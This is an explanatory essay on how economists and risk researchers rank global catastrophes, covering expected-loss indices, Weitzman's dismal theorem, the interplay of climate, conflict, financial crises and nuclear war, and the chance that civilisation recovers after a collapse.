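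The index also gives more weight to places that produce more. War between states accounts for 36% of Tokyo's GDP at risk and 56% of Baghdad's, or about $9.4 billion and $5.5 billion. Tokyo's figure is larger because the city has far more output to lose, not because war is more likely there. Economic growth accounted for 4 percentage points of the 5.6% rise in the total between the 2018 and 2019 editions, and changes in the threats accounted for only 1.3.

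### Why crashes come first

An invented city shows how the method produces its order. The city produces $500 billion a year. A market crash leaves its output 10% below the baseline in the first year, 6% in the second and 2% in the third, after which it has recovered. The total loss is 18% of a year's output, or $90 billion. If the chance of a crash is 4% a year, the expected loss is

0.04 × $90 billion = $3.6 billion a year

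A war would cost the city two years of output but has only a 0.2% chance of happening each year. An event that would permanently destroy the city has a 0.01% chance.

| Invented event | Annual chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash | 4% | $90 billion | $3.6 billion |
| War | 0.2% | $1,000 billion | $2 billion |
| Permanent destruction, counting five years | 0.01% | $2,500 billion | $0.25 billion |
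| Permanent destruction, counting all future years | 0.01% | $50,000 billion | $5 billion |

The crash ranks above the war because it is 20 times as likely, while the war costs only 11 times as much. This is a proper use of expected value, and real crashes are common enough to justify a high rank. The problem is with the last two rows, where the result depends on how many years of losses analysts count. If they stop after five years, permanent destruction of the city costs only two and a half times as much as a war from which it recovers. If they count every future year, assuming 2% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, permanent destruction moves from last place to first.

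That last figure depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4% instead of 3%, the loss halves to $25,000 billion and destruction again ranks below the crash. The Cambridge researchers produce their index for insurers and businesses, so they have good reason to avoid such calculations and look three years ahead. That horizon is sensible for a company deciding how much cover to buy, but it means the ranking is little help in judging which danger could end civilisation.

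The recovery rate matters for the same reason. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies calculates that raising the 101 slowest-recovering cities to the fastest level of recovery would cut their GDP at risk by 31%. Recovery depends partly on outside help, as it did in past banking crises, so these rates would be far too optimistic for a worldwide collapse.

### What a war would cost over five years

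Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the same Cambridge centre on nine "systemic risk" scenarios, each at three levels of severity. They cover 107 countries instead of a sample of cities. Lloyd's *Geopolitical conflict scenario* estimates that a geopolitical conflict would cost the world $7.8 trillion over five years in the mildest version and $50 trillion in the most extreme, with an average of $14.5 trillion. Lloyd's (2023) estimates that a run of extreme weather causing crop failures and shortages of food and water would cost $5 trillion over the same period. The series also includes a scenario for economic stagnation, its nearest equivalent to a financial crisis.

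These averages are much larger than GDP at risk because they assume that the event happens. Lloyd's gives each severity a probability for the next five years, but in the average the probabilities only determine how much weight each severity gets. That is why the average for conflict can exceed the loss in its mildest version. To get an expected loss, one must multiply by the chance that any of the three versions occurs. If that chance were 5% for conflict, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss would be

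0.05 × $14.5 trillion = $725 billion over five years

or $145 billion a year. The weather scenario would match it if its chance were 14.5%. Conflict is therefore the costlier danger if it happens, but weather would rank higher on expected loss if it were more than 2.9 times as likely.

The extreme version can have at most about 16% of the weight in the $14.5 trillion average, because any more would push the average higher even if the mildest version had all the rest. Its $50 trillion loss is still well short of collapse. World output is now over $110 trillion a year, so the loss is less than a tenth of five years' production. RAND's assessment put the possible cost of a nuclear war at hundreds of trillions of dollars.

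### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected losses treat ten losses of $1 billion as no worse than one loss of $10 billion. Economists usually reject this for very large losses, because a dollar matters more to someone who has almost nothing. They describe the effect with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. A common choice is

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

*C* is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η). If η is 2, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level as it is at today's level.

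Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. The answer is the expected value of *M* = β*C*^(−η), where β is a discount for time. Under his "dismal theorem", this value is infinite when we are unsure how widely outcomes could vary and nothing limits how bad they could get.

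Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with each further tenfold fall a tenth as likely. With η at 2, the first possibility adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the value of the extra unit, the second adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the third adds 100. The total has no limit because each further tenfold fall makes the extra unit 100 times as valuable but is only 10 times less likely.

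Weitzman argues that such heavy tails are hard to avoid. If we knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, a bell curve might describe them, and the probability of more extreme outcomes would fall very quickly. But we have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, and allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes much more likely. More evidence makes the tail thinner but never removes the problem, because the evidence includes no disasters of this size.

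To keep the answer finite, Weitzman put a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ (lambda), which represents the value that society places on its own survival:

floor = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

In this notation the theorem is

E[*M* | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

where E means the expected value. If η is 2 and λ is 100, roughly the value of an individual life in multiples of annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. An extra unit there is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If λ is 1,000, the floor is 0.1% and the extra unit is worth a million times as much. Nobody knows which value of λ is right for a civilisation, and it could determine the whole result.

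To illustrate the danger, Weitzman used a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10 °C, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. These figures were deliberately rough and now look too high. In 2021 the IPCC put the chance of more than 5 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 5%, though Weitzman's figures also allowed for slower effects, such as methane escaping from thawing ground. How seriously to take the theorem for climate change depends on the exact numbers, although the theorem itself doesn't.

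### Nordhaus's reply and the value of zero

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, first replied in 2009 and expanded his argument in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objects that the utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Under this function, we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^20 or smaller, a policy nobody would accept. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

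He also questions the heavy tail. He uses ice-core records of past temperatures and carbon dioxide to derive an upper limit of about 12 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. A firm limit on warming would remove the infinity, provided that the damage at 12 °C is also limited. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that we know so little about damage at high temperatures that a limit on temperature hardly helps.

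For evidence on damage, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He fitted a power law: the chance that output falls to a fraction *c* of its old level is proportional to *c*^*a*. The exponent *a* was 4.2 for all falls of more than about 15%, but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a typical exponent, he concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's actual aversion to risk.

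The draft's threshold of 4 for η appears to be too high. It is correct for total utility, but Weitzman's theorem is about the value of one extra unit of consumption, for which the threshold is 3. With an exponent of 3, each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the last. If η is also 3, an extra unit is 1,000 times more valuable after each fall, so the contributions never shrink and their total is infinite. The choice between 3 and 4 matters because *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives the usual range for η as 2 to 5. The data are also a doubtful guide to a worldwide disaster, because all the most extreme falls come from Liberia, and the rest of the world was still functioning at the time.

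Other critics pointed out that society need not save everything even if the first unit saved has infinite value. If people could guarantee that even a modest amount would reach the future, consumption could never fall to zero and the best amount to save would be finite. Millner (2013) replies in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* that nobody can guarantee this when the climate may ruin whatever people set aside. Spending on cleaner energy only changes the odds, and under some standard assumptions the expected loss remains infinite.

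Millner finds the objection about the utility function the most convincing. A slightly different function gives finite answers even with heavy tails, but somebody then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, an ethical question that the infinite answer had hidden. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that real societies would not pay an unlimited amount, but he replies that removing the infinity leaves a number that depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail.

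The theorem is of limited use for ranking. Nuclear war's consequences are also poorly known and potentially enormous, so the same reasoning could make its expected loss infinite. Two infinite losses cannot be ranked, and if analysts impose a limit to make them finite, the ranking may depend on the limit they choose.

Another problem with using consumption per person is that it ignores how many people are alive. Millner notes that both sides implicitly judge the future this way, by its average well-being. If a war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all production, average consumption would be unchanged, so the war would count as no economic loss.

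### Why dangers cannot be valued one at a time

Governments normally test a project by comparing its benefits with its costs. Martin and Pindyck show that this test can fail for catastrophes, because preventing one may be so expensive that it changes how much people can afford to spend on preventing the next. Someone who has already given up a third of their income will find a further 20% cut much more painful than they would have before.

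They measure the benefit of averting catastrophe *i* as *w*ᵢ, the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to be rid of it. The cost, τᵢ, is the share it would actually have to give up. They then convert both into utility:

*B*ᵢ = (1 − *w*ᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

*K*ᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

The best policy is the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

*V* = (1 + sum of the *B*ᵢ) / (product of the (1 + *K*ᵢ))

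In their words, "benefits add but costs multiply". The result requires η to be above 1. At exactly 1, the ordinary test works.

One example in the paper has three catastrophes and an η of 2. Society would give up 50% of consumption to avert the first, which would cost 33%. It would give up 37.5% to avert either of the others, which would cost 20% each. Averting any one of them alone is well worth the cost. In utility terms, the benefit *B* is 1 and the cost *K* is 0.5 for the first, while *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each of the others.

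| Catastrophes averted | Consumption left after paying | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| First | 67% | 1.33 |
| Second | 80% | 1.28 |
| First and second | 53% | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 64% | 1.41 |
| All three | 43% | 1.37 |

The best policy is to live with the first of the three dangers, which is the worst, and avert the other two. This holds even though each is worth averting by itself, and a government that could avert only one should choose the first. Even an accurate ranking of dangers by severity therefore does not show which ones a government should avert.

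Martin and Pindyck also tried rough real-world figures for seven catastrophes, including climate change and nuclear terrorism but not nuclear war, financial crisis or political breakdown. They assumed that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% annual chance and would reduce consumption by 20% on average. For nuclear terrorism, they assumed a 4% annual chance and a loss of about 5.6%, with deaths converted into an equivalent loss of consumption. Multiplying chance by loss gives nuclear terrorism an expected loss nearly three times that of climate change.

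Their fuller calculation gives the same order when η, the measure of risk aversion, is 2. Society would give up 8.6% of consumption to be rid of nuclear terrorism and 4.8% to be rid of climate catastrophe. When η is 4, climate catastrophe ranks higher, at 18% against 14.1% for nuclear terrorism, although the probabilities and damages are the same. Greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare, large losses, which GDP at risk counts as no worse than many small ones.

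The best policy also depends on η. With η at 2, it is best to avert five of the seven dangers and leave climate change and earthquakes, even though averting either is worth more than it costs. With η at 4, it is best to avert climate change too, but not bioterrorism or storms. Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are speculative, and their 4% annual chance of nuclear terrorism now looks high. The example is better evidence that priorities depend on attitudes to risk than that any particular danger should come first.

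### How much output will warming cost?

Estimates of the damage from warming vary about as much as estimates of the chance of nuclear war. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), using the latest version of Nordhaus's model, estimated that 3 °C of warming would reduce world output by about 3%. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) compared countries' growth in hot and cool years, and estimated that unchecked warming would leave average income 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

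Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about what happens after a hot year. The damage stays small if output falls by 1% and then returns to its old path, but it accumulates if growth never makes up the loss. Slowing growth from 2% to 1.7% a year would leave output 20% lower after 75 years than it would otherwise have been. The records are too short and too noisy to settle which pattern is right.

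Newer studies have mostly raised the estimates. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) used global temperature instead of each country's own weather, and found that 1 °C of warming lowers world output by 12%. Timothy Neal and colleagues (2025) added the effects of weather elsewhere, such as a failed harvest in a trading partner, which raised the projected loss in 2100 from about 11% to 40% on the highest emissions path. Both results make sense, since a country can import food when only its own harvest fails, but less easily when harvests fail in many countries at once. However, there is only one observation of global temperature a year, so it is hard to separate the effect of heat from the effects of other events that year.

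In December 2025 *Nature* retracted the best-known recent estimate of income loss from climate change. The paper, published in April 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, reported that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income by mid-century, whatever happened to emissions. Critics found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s. Leaving out that country reduced the projected loss in 2100 on a high emissions path from 62% to 23%. Another critique showed that the paper understated the uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as too independent of one another. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the data and changed their method, which gave a loss of 17% by mid-century with a wider range, but the changes were too large for a normal correction.

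The similar mid-century figure is less reassuring than it looks, because both the data and the method changed. The retraction is no evidence that warming will do little economic damage, since the other high estimates use different methods, but it is a good reason not to rank climate change by any single study.

Even the low estimate, a 3% loss every year, is about ten times the 0.3% of output at risk from market crashes in the Cambridge index. But the two figures cover different periods, since the world has not yet reached 3 °C of warming and the Cambridge index covers only the next three years. Climate change could therefore rank below crashes in an index for the next few years and far above them in one for the end of the century.

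None of these losses amounts to collapse by itself. If income per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be 4.4 times today's level after 75 years. Losing 62% of that, the highest figure above, would still leave people about 70% richer than they are now. But the estimates come from decades of ordinary weather, during which most governments, banks and trade routes kept working, so they don't cover what warming would cost if it helped to break those systems.

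## How one breakdown sets off another

Most published rankings list nuclear war and climate change as separate problems. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) calls this misleading and suggests that humanity faces one overall catastrophic risk, to which war, warming and other things contribute. For example, the worst harm from climate change would probably come through conflict, famine and mass displacement, not directly from heat. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) also describes its five risks as deeply interconnected, although it covers each in its own section.

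If these dangers do harm mainly by triggering one another, a ranking may only reflect how researchers label disasters with several causes. The problem is more serious the more often one breakdown causes another, and the evidence is much better for some links than for others.

### From bank failures to extreme politics

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied how people vote after systemic banking crises, using data on 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. These countries had 103 crises in that period, or about one per country every 28 years. Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. The far left made no significant gain. In a stricter analysis that tracked votes from the start of the recession and controlled for growth and inflation, the far right's vote share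 rose by about 30%, which would take a party from 6% to just under 8%.

Equally deep recessions without a banking crisis had much weaker political effects. Voters may excuse a slump that follows an oil shock, but not one that follows reckless lending and a bailout. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch report in *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015) that street protests also more than doubled after banking crises. Ten years later, most of these measures were back to normal.

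Financial crises therefore do affect politics, but the effect usually falls well short of political breakdown. The "far right" in this study ranges from the Nazis to the UK Independence Party, and most of the gains since 1945 went to newer populist parties. None of the banking crises since 1945 ended a democracy in these countries. The Political Instability Task Force also found that recession, inflation and debt did not improve its forecasts of breakdown.

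Germany is the exception. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2022) found that the Nazi vote rose more in cities whose firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in 1931. Italy and Japan also had banking crises in the 1920s before they turned to conquest. If between one and three of the 103 crises helped to cause a world war, the rate is 1% to 3%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so a crash would have to lead to something considerably worse to reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

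### From heat and drought to civil war

Statistical studies of climate and conflict usually compare a place with itself in hotter and cooler periods, so that lasting differences between countries do not distort the result. In *Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) combined 55 such studies and found that conflict between groups increases by 11.3% on average when temperature rises by one standard deviation. That is a typical year-to-year swing, about 0.4 °C in an African country. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, an update by some of the same researchers, covers 80 studies and finds a smaller effect, about 4.9% to 9.8% according to World Commerce Review's *Climate change and conflict*.

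Current policies imply roughly another 1.4 °C of warming by 2100, which is about three and a half of those swings. Simple multiplication gives 17% to 34% more group conflict. If political breakdowns increased in proportion, the world would have three and a half to four new ones a year instead of three. This is a rough guide, because people may adapt to gradual warming more than they can to one hot year, or warming may pass a threshold that no past hot year reached.

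Rehman and Jaramillo, in *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, matched weather to conflict month by month in 168 countries from 2013 to 2022. Higher temperatures made existing conflicts worse. They estimate that on a high-emissions path, the share of the population killed in a typical country at war would be 12.3% higher by 2060. That would be a serious loss of life, but the increase is far too small to turn an ordinary civil war into a global catastrophe.

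Researchers on climate and conflict have disagreed for years, so Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, used structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and comparing expert judgements. They interviewed 11 experts for six to eight hours each, then brought them together for two days. The group included some of the most vocal opponents in the dispute, according to New Security Beat, a website on environment and security.

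The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked it low on a list of 16 causes, well below poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of conflict, and rated its influence the most uncertain of the 16. On average, they thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of past conflicts. They gave a 13% chance that it would substantially raise conflict risk in a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and a 26% chance at 4 °C. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10% to 50%.

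The 5% figure is a share of past conflicts, while the others, including the 26%, are probabilities of a future increase, so together they don't show a steady rise. The experts also had to assume that societies stay as they are now, although a richer world would probably have fewer civil wars at any temperature. The study covers only conflict within countries, so it provides no direct evidence about war between nuclear powers.

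Researchers also disagree about how countries are selected for study. Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, found that the literature mentions countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as others. They concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate and conflict and cannot explain why many places stay peaceful under climate stress. According to New Security Beat, Solomon Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 review, replied that they had invented a "bias boogeyman" without showing that any earlier study was wrong. *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* finds that some extra attention to violent places may be justified, but that researchers also favour former British colonies and other countries that are easy to study.

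This criticism is strongest against case studies. If someone examines only countries that had both a drought and a war, the two will seem linked. Comparing Kenya in hot years with Kenya in cool years avoids that problem, but the result may not apply to Norway. So the selection of countries is a better reason to doubt how widely the effect applies than to doubt that it exists.

### From domestic turmoil to nuclear war

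Political breakdown could lead to nuclear war if a government lost control of its weapons, or if a weak leader started a conflict abroad or felt unable to back down from one. Historians have few cases to learn from. In August 1991, coup plotters in Moscow cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, from the equipment he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch, but the coup collapsed within days. In April 1961, rebel French generals seized Algiers while a nuclear device was waiting for a test in the Sahara, and France detonated it before they could take it.

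Neither episode led to nuclear war, but as with near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, that is only weak evidence of safety.

More data exist on whether unstable states start conventional wars. In 1995 the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries moving towards democracy were more likely to go to war, and they later narrowed this to countries with weak institutions. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson (2009) showed that the narrower result depended on a small cluster of wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. A government in trouble may also be too busy at home to fight anyone else. Any specific estimate of how much domestic turmoil raises the chance of nuclear war would be hard to defend on this evidence.

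In 2018 Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett listed 14 routes to nuclear war and found 60 historical incidents across 12 of them, a little less than one a year. SJ Beard and colleagues argued in 2021 that, given this frequency, the world has avoided nuclear war because governments defused the incidents, not because incidents were rare. Climate change or political disorder might make governments worse at defusing them.

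A small decline in the share of such incidents that governments defuse could greatly increase the risk of nuclear war. If, purely for illustration, they defuse 99.9%, the chance of nuclear war over a century is about 8% at the historical rate of incidents. If they defuse 99%, it is about 56%. Nobody has measured the actual share or how much a drought or a coup would change it. This is the most important gap in the argument that the dangers are all one, because nuclear war is the clearest way for a moderate political or climatic shock to become a global catastrophe within a few years.

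### From nuclear war to broken trade

The evidence that war disrupts trade is much stronger. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor (2010) studied wars since 1870 and found that trade between enemies fell by more than 80% and took years to recover. Trade with neutral countries also fell, though by much less. Financial markets can close even sooner. The London and New York stock exchanges both closed on 31 July 1914, before Britain had entered the First World War, and stayed closed for months.

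Models of food trade show how a nuclear war could lead to food shortages. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) examined a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Stored food and trade could largely make up for the first bad harvest. But by the fifth year, the world would have 13% less maize and wheat, and 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion would have lost more than 20% of their supply.

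Florian Jehn and colleagues (2025) modelled trade in four staple crops after a nuclear war that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Most countries would lose between half and all of their imports, mainly because cooling would hit the big exporters hardest. If a worldwide infrastructure failure reduced harvests by as much, the losses would be spread more evenly, and most countries would lose only a quarter to a half of their imports. Losing a few big exporters can therefore do more damage than the average fall in harvests suggests.

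Economists have done much less to model what would happen to payments and credit. A country with grain to sell might have no safe way to be paid for it. Because these effects would come after a nuclear war had started, they are a reason to expect more deaths from such a war but don't make one more likely.

### Risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes likelier or worse without being one itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview, Ord suggests measuring a risk factor by imagining a world without it. Its contribution is

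P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe if the factor were removed)

Ord guesses that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut total existential risk this century by about a tenth. Since Ord puts the total at one in six, that is roughly 1.7 percentage points. Ord also guesses that the risk would fall by 0.1% to 1% if climate change were no longer an issue. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, takes the climate figure to mean percentage points of total risk, which fits Ord's remark that climate change is probably bigger as a risk factor than as a direct risk.

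Ord estimates the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, so the guess is between one and ten times as large. The lower end is hard to interpret, because removing climate change would also remove that direct 0.1%, leaving nothing for the indirect effects.

Most of the indirect risk comes from dangers other than these four. Ord thinks stress on governments and international institutions could increase the largest risks, such as those from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He puts those two at about 13% together, so the stress would account for about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who put them at 1% would, by the same reasoning, get less than 0.1 percentage points. So two people who agree completely about the climate can still disagree more than tenfold about how dangerous it is as a risk factor.

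Ord is more doubtful that two disasters will coincide. If two independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of both is only 0.01%. For the combination to matter much, one would have to make the other far more likely. In Ord's example, extreme climate change has a 5% chance of happening and would make a natural pandemic ten times more dangerous. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 0.01%, so this would add less than 0.005 percentage points to the total risk.

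The contributions of risk factors also cannot be added together. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that requires both a severe drought and a failing government. Preventing either one would cut the risk by two percentage points, but preventing both would still cut it by only two, not four.

### The spiral that SJ Beard and colleagues describe

In their 2021 paper, SJ Beard and colleagues start from the view that humans can adapt to most things. A change would cause a global catastrophe only if it were too profound or too rapid for people to adapt, required more coordination than they can manage, or actively undermined their efforts. Beard and colleagues conclude that greenhouse warming alone is unlikely to be profound or rapid enough, so they look for indirect routes and describe one through ecosystems, food and politics.

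Warming damages soils, pollinators and water supplies, which reduces harvests. Hunger contributes to conflict and state failure. Governments in conflict stop protecting forests and fisheries, which damages ecosystems further and reduces the next harvest. "Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk" calls this a "global systems death spiral" and warns that a shrinking society might no longer have the resources to reverse it.

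There is some evidence for each step, but a loop becomes a runaway spiral only if the effects are strong enough. If one trip round the loop produces *g* times the original damage *s*, the total damage is

*s* + *sg* + *sg*² + … = *s* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.3, the loop adds 43% to the original damage. If it is 0.9, the total is ten times the original damage, and at 1 or above the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. The paper gives no estimate of *g*. Since experts rank climate low among the causes of past civil wars, I would expect it to be well below 1 at moderate warming, at least when farm yields are still rising. But the past is a poor guide to 4 °C, or to several large harvests failing at once.

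### Features of the global system

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe four contributions to catastrophic risk:

- **Hazards** are the events or processes that start the harm, such as a nuclear war or a drought.
- **Amplification** is what makes the harm much larger than its direct effects.
- **Vulnerability** is how badly a given hazard would affect a system.
- **Latent risk** stays dormant until conditions change. If countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, a war that stopped the spraying would cause sudden warming.

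In their view, the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks because it is more connected and less diverse, and because more people depend on complex technology to survive. They use the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year, and the tied set has a 0.1% chance. Tying them cuts the expected number of fallen ladders from one a year to a tenth of one, but it raises the chance of losing all 100 from practically zero to 0.1%. An index of expected losses would therefore show an improvement even though the risk of collapse had risen.

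Timing matters more in the polycrisis framework of Michael Lawrence and colleagues (2024). As Arnscheidt and colleagues explain it, slow stresses weaken a system, a trigger then pushes it out of its normal state, and a crisis follows. A polycrisis occurs when several such crises become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The events of 2010 and 2011 fit this pattern fairly well. Several Arab countries relied on imported wheat and had many young people out of work. After drought and fire ruined much of its harvest, Russia banned wheat exports, and bread prices rose shortly before the Arab uprisings. Scholars still dispute how much the price of bread mattered, and they can't settle the question using this framework.

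A 2023 study for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looked for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The researchers surveyed experts about 302 hazards and narrowed these down to ten, according to Existential Crunch. The ten include nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, international armed conflict, infrastructure disruption and deadly pandemics. The researchers left out climate change because they treat it as a driver that worsens several of the ten. Financial shocks and civil unrest were among the 302 hazards but not the final ten. This is some evidence that experts do not expect a crash or unrest to escalate into a global catastrophe, though the selection gives no probabilities and experts may know less about how crises escalate through banks than through viruses.

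### World3

The best-known attempt to quantify such links is World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. As resources run down, industry spends more of its capital on extracting them, which leaves less for factories and farms. Pollution lowers harvests and shortens lives after a delay. In the model's standard run, growth continues into the early twenty-first century, and then industrial output, food and finally population decline steeply.

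Graham Turner (2008) compared the scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021) used newer data and found the closest fit with two other scenarios. One, with twice the original resources, ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other, with rapid technical progress, ends in a much milder decline. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) refitted the model to recent data, and it again produced a collapse, with somewhat later peaks.

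These checks are weaker evidence than they seem. The scenarios differ mainly in what happens after growth stops, but the data come from a period when nearly everything was still growing. Two scenarios with very different endings fit the data about equally well, so the data are little help in predicting the ending.

In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex found that they could postpone the collapse in the World3 model indefinitely by adding technical progress of one or two per cent a year to the parts of the model that lacked it. Nordhaus criticised the model on similar grounds. Its defenders reply that technology takes capital and time, and that progress may not arrive where people need it. That is a fair point, but it means the result depends largely on an assumption about future technology, which fitting the model to past data cannot confirm.

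World3 is of limited use for comparing the four dangers because it contains no wars, banks or governments. Its pollution variable covers something like climate change, but only as part of a general index. Each run also produces a single path rather than a probability.

### Links without probabilities

A sceptic can fairly object that a diagram in which everything affects everything else gives no probabilities. Arnscheidt and colleagues largely concede this. They describe "deep uncertainty", in which people can neither list all the possible outcomes nor agree on how likely they are, and they acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model. Researchers have repeatedly measured the size of only two of the links above, from finance to votes and from temperature to conflict, and both effects are modest.

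But ignoring the links between breakdowns is also an assumption. An analyst who estimates deaths from 3 °C of warming by counting only the effects of heat and poor harvests is in effect setting the chance of a resulting war at zero. Zero is probably closer to the truth than assuming a collapse, but it is too low.

The links also don't necessarily raise the total risk, because the historical rate of war already includes wars that followed droughts, crashes and revolutions. Adding more risk for those causes would count them twice, unless they are becoming more common or more likely to lead to war. There is good reason to expect warming to make droughts more common, but banking crises show no clear trend.

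### Counting one war twice

Suppose there is a 5% chance of nuclear war this century, and a one-in-five chance that such a war would start because of a drought caused by warming. A researcher could count this risk in at least three ways.

| Method | Nuclear war | Climate change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the weapons used | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| By what started the war | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Under both headings | 5% | 1% | 6% |

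*Invented figures*

The last row counts the drought wars twice, so its total is too high. The figure for each cause is still correct as a measure of how much risk would disappear without that cause. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove all five points of risk, and preventing the droughts would remove one. If the drought led to war by bringing down a government, the same point could be counted a third time under political breakdown. The figures therefore shouldn't be added up. If one researcher gives 0% for climate change and another gives 1%, they don't necessarily disagree about the climate, because they may have assigned the drought wars to different causes.

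The causes of Syria's civil war, for example, are hard to separate. A severe drought from 2007 to 2010 preceded the war. *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (2025) combines an estimate of how much human emissions had strengthened the drought with research on how climate affects conflict. It finds that climate change contributed discernibly to the risk of conflict but was unlikely to be responsible for most of it.

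The share of a risk that one cause accounts for is

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁

where *R*₁ is the risk with the cause and *R*₀ is the risk without it. If the annual risk of civil war was 5% with the stronger drought and would have been 4.5% without it, climate change accounts for 10% of the risk. Bad government might account for 80% of the same risk and poverty for 60%, because the war might have needed all three. Shares calculated in this way can add up to well over 100%, and a researcher who wants them to add up to exactly 100% has to choose a rule for dividing the overlap.

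## Whether civilisation would recover

Writers who care most about the long-term future consider a permanent collapse the worst kind, so they need to know the chance of recovery as well as the chance of collapse.

War records, crop models and economic estimates are mainly evidence about how likely a collapse is. Few people have studied whether civilisation would recover from one. Governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which nearly everyone is dead, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

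### Would anyone be left?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez used three cases to examine whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the loss, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water and effective government.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Extinction |
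|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure destroyed, severe cooling | Nuclear war | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure destroyed, severe cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

(One sentence about the last case calls extinction "fairly likely". Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the analysis, pointed out that this looks like a slip, since it contradicts what she writes elsewhere.)

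Rodriguez expects survivors to have a "grace period" of one to ten years, in which they live on stored food and other leftover supplies. Many would die fighting over these, until the supplies could support those who remained. The rest would have time to learn to farm, fish or hunt. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thinks more than 50 million of them would still have the skills and land to feed themselves even after half of humanity had died.

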